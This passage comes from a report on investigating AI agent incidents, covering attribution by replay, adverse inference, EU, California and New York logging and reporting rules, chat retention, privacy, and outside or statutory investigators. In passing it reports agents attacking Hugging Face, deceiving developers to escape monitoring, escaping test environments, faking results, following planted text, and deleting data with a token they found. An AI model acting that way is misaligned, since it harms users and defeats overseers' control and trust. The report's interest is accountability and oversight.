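In their design, recorders outside the agents' control log every model call, tool use, message between agents, memory change and task handover. Each recorder numbers its entries, so a missing entry leaves a visible gap. Before the system starts work, its operator also signs a list of what the recorders will capture, so an investigator can later tell whether a missing record was lost or was never planned. The records provide no evidence about anything that doesn't pass through the recorders. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) instead builds traceable signs into the text as the agents write it, so that an investigator can work out from the output which agent was responsible.

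For a causal claim, *HANSARD* relies on replays with one agent or event removed. The effect of removing agent *a*, written *v*(*a*), is the resulting drop in the probability of harm. Sardianos and colleagues then compare the effect of removing every agent with the sum of the individual effects:

ρ = [*v*(all) − Σ*v*(*a*)] / *v*(all)

Suppose two agents can each pay an invoice, and either will do so if the other does not. Removing one changes nothing, so both individual effects are zero, but removing both prevents the payment. That gives ρ = (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, which means the arrangement caused the harm and no single agent was decisive. If instead one agent must approve the payment and the other must send it, removing either prevents it, and ρ = (1 − 2) / 1 = −1. ρ is harder to interpret in a mixed system, and nobody has yet tested it on real cases. A company may also have installed two similar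 agents for reliability, which would produce a high ρ even if nobody did anything wrong.

The tiers are so strict that every finding stays at E0 if nobody installed independent recorders beforehand, however good the other evidence is. By that rule, the NTSB's conclusions about the Tempe crash would be hypotheses, even though Volvo's modules confirmed the car's motion and few people would dispute what the software did. *HANSARD* is also an unbuilt design. Its most useful rule for current investigations is that if replays find no cause, the report should state how far the investigator searched and should not clear anyone.

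### When somebody destroyed the evidence

When one side in a lawsuit has destroyed evidence or won't produce it, the court can presume that the evidence would have hurt that side. This is called an adverse inference. In *Armory v Delamirie*, an English case from 1722, a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith did not produce them in court, so the judge told the jury to assume that they were of the finest quality and to set the damages accordingly.

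In American federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers lost electronic records. It applies when a party should have kept a record for a current or expected lawsuit but lost it because they didn't take reasonable steps to keep it, and the record can't be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to make up for the harm. The jury may presume that the record was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if the court finds that this party intended to deprive the other side of it. Carelessness isn't enough, although some other courts are less demanding.

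The printer would have little basis for an adverse inference if the publisher's software deleted the document on schedule before anyone complained, but a strong one if a manager received a letter from the printer's lawyers and then emptied the folder to keep the document from them. The requirement of intent also makes statistical sense. People who destroy a document on purpose usually have a reason to fear it, whereas a routine deletion is equally likely whatever the document contained, so a jury can't infer anything about the contents from a routine deletion.

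An adverse inference helps a court decide who loses a disputed point, but it doesn't establish how the failure happened. The jury could presume that the document would have hurt the publisher. It might have done so either by containing planted text, which would show that the folder was insecure, or by being clean, which would show that the agent was unreliable. An engineer can't tell from the presumption which is true. The court also has to be sure that the evidence is gone, since an expert may recover it, as happened with the crash data that Tesla said it did not have.

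A proposed European directive on AI liability would have helped people who could not prove how an AI system caused their loss. In some cases, courts could have presumed causation unless the defendant disproved it. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### What can investigators establish without logs?

The publisher's investigator may never learn why the agent chose the wrong account, but could still learn that it could pay any account without approval. The software has to store its permissions to work, so they usually survive an accident. Someone may have tightened them since, so the investigator would need a dated backup, a contract or an employee's statement to establish what they were at the time of the payment.

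Other weaknesses also leave evidence outside the agent's logs. An investigator can check whether a usable backup exists by trying to restore it. A bank's settings show whether a second person had to approve large payments, and job descriptions and interviews can show whether anyone was supposed to review the small ones. Without a log, it is harder to establish whether a reviewer actually looked at a particular payment.

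In the PocketOS incident, Railway's statement and documentation were enough to reveal the weaknesses in the token, the delete command and the backups, without the agent's reasoning trace. The NTSB could have established its findings about Uber's staffing and missing safety plan from interviews and company documents, even if the car's computer had been destroyed.

An investigator still has to show that a weakness mattered in this case, because many companies with poor controls have no accident. For the publisher, the test is whether a second approval for payments to new accounts would have stopped the payment. It probably would have, whether the cause was planted text or an ordinary mistake. Structural engineers use the same test when they lack a figure. A filter for planted text would have helped under only one of these explanations, so the publisher should care whether the right figure is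 24 or 84 per cent before buying one.

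## Which records must be kept, and who may examine them?

The publisher's investigator could not determine the cause because a document had disappeared from a shared folder. The European Union's AI Act has some of the most detailed logging rules of any AI law, but it would not have required the publisher to keep a copy. Its logging rules cover only "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring, for credit scoring or as safety components in medical devices. An agent that pays invoices, refunds customers or edits code would usually fall outside them.

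### Logs of high-risk systems

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the basic duty. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events that help people identify risks and monitor the system after its release. The article lists specific records only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those systems must log when each use began and ended, which database they searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result.

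For other systems, the article doesn't mention the context window, the system prompt or the model version. A hiring system that logged only times, statuses and final scores might comply, but the language models Zhu and Pu tested could almost never find the origin of a fault from such records.

The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, must keep the logs for at least six months, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Each has to keep only the logs under its own control, and data protection law can shorten the period. Six months may be too short, since someone rejected by a hiring system in January may not learn until October that it rejected most applicants over 50. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so a regulator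 could argue that a hiring company should have kept its logs for longer, but the company might already have deleted them.

These duties have not started yet. The Digital Omnibus, which amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The final text (Council of the EU, 2026) postpones the logging and retention rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore release a hiring system in November 2027 and never have to keep logs for it under the Act, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

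### Reporting an incident in Europe

Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and breaches of fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets deadlines that run from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have similar deadlines if they have signed the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025.

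| Type of incident | High-risk system | General-purpose model, under the code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |

Few investigators could establish a cause in two days, so Article 73 allows an incomplete first report. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but it doesn't have to wait for their permission. The lack of a permission requirement matters less for software than it would for a crashed car, because a provider can copy the faulty version before repairing the original. But the article does not require a copy, so a provider that notified the authorities and then overwrote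 the faulty version would arguably have complied. It is also unclear whether the rule covers an emergency rollback, since a rollback is a repair rather than part of an investigation.

The Omnibus postponed the rules that define a high-risk system but not Article 73, so the article probably has little practical effect before December 2027. The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2025, but Latvia's central bank still listed that guidance as a draft after the Omnibus.

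The duties for general-purpose models already apply. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that developers of models with "systemic risk" must document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The code calls for a root cause analysis that covers the outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. Most of that is failure analysis, because it concerns the model and its safeguards rather than the managers who approved the release. Signatories should also send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, file a final report within 60 days after that, and keep the documentation for at least five years.

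OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required this report but may not require one for future incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more details about recent incidents: how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

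### California and New York

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California added a requirement that September with SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm: injury or death after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, injury or death after a developer loses control of a model, and catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of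 catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubt that the Hugging Face attack qualified. It injured nobody, which leaves only the fourth category. Whether the agents deceived OpenAI depends on details that were not public in July, and a data theft with limited damage is far from a catastrophe. They object that regulators need a report to find out whether deception occurred, so the law should not make deception a condition for reporting. The objection is strong and applies to most early reports, since a company rarely knows the cause of an incident when it first notices one.

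California gives developers 15 days to file a required report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, as Sidhu and colleagues note. New York allows 72 hours. The reports need to contain little more than the date and a short summary. Neither law appears to require developers to keep logs of how people use their models. California's SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a published safety document to keep the full version for five years.

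### What companies keep by choice

Outside those laws, retention depends mostly on company policy and contracts. The large chatbot companies' policies, as they stood in late 2025, differed considerably:

| Service | Usual period | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes a chat, then up to 30 days | Legal or security reasons |
| Claude, consumer accounts | Up to 30 days after deletion | Five years if the user allows training on the chats; up to two years if a chat breaks the usage rules |
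| Gemini app | 18 months by default | 72 hours with activity history off; up to three years for chats that staff have reviewed |

An investigator who arrives six weeks after an accident may therefore find a complete record or nothing, depending on a setting the user chose for other reasons.

Business customers can sometimes get a zero-retention contract, under which the provider does not store their prompts or the model's answers after processing them. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this, but it leaves the customer's own logs as the only record of the exchange. Customers with these contracts should keep a copy of what they send and receive, especially if their agents can spend money or delete data.

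Logs are also of limited use without the model that produced them. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Storing weights is much cheaper than keeping an old model available to customers. The promise makes later replays possible but gives outsiders no right to run them. It also does not cover the server software, where Anthropic found the three bugs of August 2025.

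### The privacy case against keeping everything

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. If a company stores all these conversations for years, hackers may steal them, police and litigants may use them, and its own staff may read them out of curiosity. Removing names helps only partly, because researchers have repeatedly recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data, as Sidhu and colleagues point out.

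The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023, and other news organisations brought similar claims. In May 2025 a magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to delete. The news organisations argued that people who had used ChatGPT to get round a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats. If so, the surviving chats would have been a biased sample, which gave the request some statistical justification.

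OpenAI objected in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands in order to protect user privacy* (2025) that the preservation order conflicted with its promises to users, nearly all of whom had nothing to do with the case. The order exempted business customers with zero-retention contracts, so it most affected the privacy of users with little bargaining power. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended in September 2025. The court later ordered it to hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the decision in January 2026.

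An incident investigator rarely needs anything so broad. For the £9,000 refund, the investigator needs one customer's session, the retrieved documents, the settings and perhaps a few hundred similar sessions for comparison. A company could delete ordinary logs after a short period and place a hold on the relevant ones as soon as somebody complains. This protects most users, but it fails when the complaint arrives after the deletion. It would help to keep less sensitive records longer. For example, the company could delete conversation text after 30 days but keep the model version, the settings, each tool command and the identifiers of the retrieved documents for two years. It would also need dated copies of those documents, because the originals may change after the agent retrieves them.

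Redaction can remove evidence. In the refund case, blacking out every name in the log would hide that two customers had the same name. If the company instead replaced each name with a code, and always used the same code for the same name, an investigator could still see the match.

As a further safeguard, aviation limits who can hear cockpit recordings. Cockpit voice recorders overwrite old audio, and federal law bars the NTSB from publishing what remains, although the board can release the relevant parts of a transcript. Pilots accept being recorded partly because of these limits. AI companies could likewise encrypt sensitive logs and open them only after a serious incident.

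### A flight recorder for robots

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a similar device for robots in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017). It would continuously record what a robot's sensors detected and relevant parts of its internal state, so investigators could work out why it acted as it did. In 2022, Winfield and colleagues published a draft standard for these recorders in social robots, such as those that keep elderly people company. They also staged mock accidents with volunteers as witnesses, because they thought a recorder would be of little use without trained investigators.

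The proposal suits a robot better than an agent like the one at PocketOS. A robot is a single machine with an owner, and its manufacturer can install a recorder in it. The PocketOS agent ran on software and servers that belonged to several companies, so no single recorder could have captured everything. A recorder between the agent and its tools would have captured the most important event, the delete command, and probably the file in which the agent found the token, but not what happened inside Railway.

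### Outsiders who enter by invitation

When an AI company lets outsiders investigate, it usually sets the terms. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues could examine and could redact any non-public information from their report. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and they had to paraphrase others. If OpenAI removed something important and did not agree with them on how to describe it, they could say so in the report. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing.

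They also disclosed a pressure that contracts can't remove. A harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and they wrote that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. The relationship also had benefits. OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps.

The most serious limit on the outside investigators was that their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. They therefore examined what the agents did but not how the company had allowed it. Readers depend on OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* for an account of why the safeguards failed. OpenAI hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its key findings. As at Cruise, the company controlled the account of its own decisions, even though outsiders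 closely examined the mechanism of the incident.

METR, where two of the three investigators work, has since asked for more. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models and study their training data. METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

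Two companies have since made longer-term arrangements. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

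Even a narrow right to redact can remove important evidence from a report. When METR assessed how fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Readers could see METR's conclusion but not the best reasons for it. The comparison with banks also overstates the assessors' independence, since a bank examiner works for a regulator and a bank can't end the arrangement. Still, assessors who are already inside a company when something goes wrong can ask staff to save evidence that would be gone before an outside team had signed a contract.

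### A board with legal powers

A reader who commented on the online version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted OpenAI to give a neutral body the access and editorial independence that the NTSB has, or legislators to force it to. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, proposed a similar body, a National Algorithms Safety Board, in 2016.

The United States has already tried something close to this for computer security. In 2022 the government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, modeled on the NTSB. The board examined how hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft key to read senior officials' email. In its 2024 report, it blamed a series of avoidable errors and an inadequate security culture at Microsoft. It also found that the company still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key, and had left a mistaken explanation on its website for months.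 Officials had discovered the intrusion only because the State Department paid extra for more detailed logs.

So an independent board can identify an organisation's failures even when records are missing. But this board had no power to compel evidence, and some of its members worked for technology companies. The government dismissed all its members in January 2025, while the board was investigating another attack. An AI board would need legal powers and secure funding. It would also have to be selective, because even the NTSB, with about 400 staff, investigates few accidents as thoroughly as the one at Tempe. It would rarely investigate a chatbot's bad advice to one person, but it might do so if the chatbot had given 10,000 people the same advice.

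### Insurers

Insurers can press for forensic investigations without a new law, because they can refuse to pay claims. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim, approve technical investigators in advance, and pool incident data. Their precedent is the Closed Claims Project, in which researchers studied medical malpractice claims and used the results to make care safer. Several contributors work for insurers or a company that specialises in AI insurance, so they have a commercial interest in the plan, but also experience of what claims files contain.

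An insurer mainly needs to know who should pay, and the terms of the policy can narrow its inquiry. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude some risks they can't yet insure, such as losses from a failure at a company that supplies the underlying model. They report that over 80 per cent of deployments depend on three such companies. An insurer that has excluded those failures would have reason to establish that the model caused the loss, but little reason to pay to find out why the model failed.

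### Learning and blame

People are more candid when their answers can't get them sued or fired. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for aviation on this principle, and regulators generally waive penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reports within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes. Trout and colleagues want a similar voluntary system for AI. The Commission has said that a report about a general-purpose model is not an admission of wrongdoing. But for high-risk systems, authorities may order measures such as a recall within seven days of receiving a report, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance*. In a doubtful case, a company could easily decide that it had not yet established a link between its system and the harm.

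Fear of liability can also keep investigators from writing things down. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found that lawyers often direct the response to a data breach to keep the findings confidential, and sometimes tell forensic firms not to produce a written report. This better protects the client in court but makes it harder for the client to learn what went wrong.

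However, liability lawsuits also uncover evidence, as the Benavides case did with Tesla's crash data. Without liability, injured people would be less likely to receive compensation, and companies would have less reason to spend money on prevention.

The NTSB's rules bar parties in suits for damages from using the board's conclusions about probable cause, but not the factual reports its investigators compile. An AI law could adopt a similar compromise by keeping an investigator's analysis and staff interviews out of court while leaving the logs, settings and model version available to both sides. Companies would still have some reason to record as little as possible, because plaintiffs could use the logs against them. The compromise would therefore work only if the law also required logging or insurers refused to cover agents without logs.
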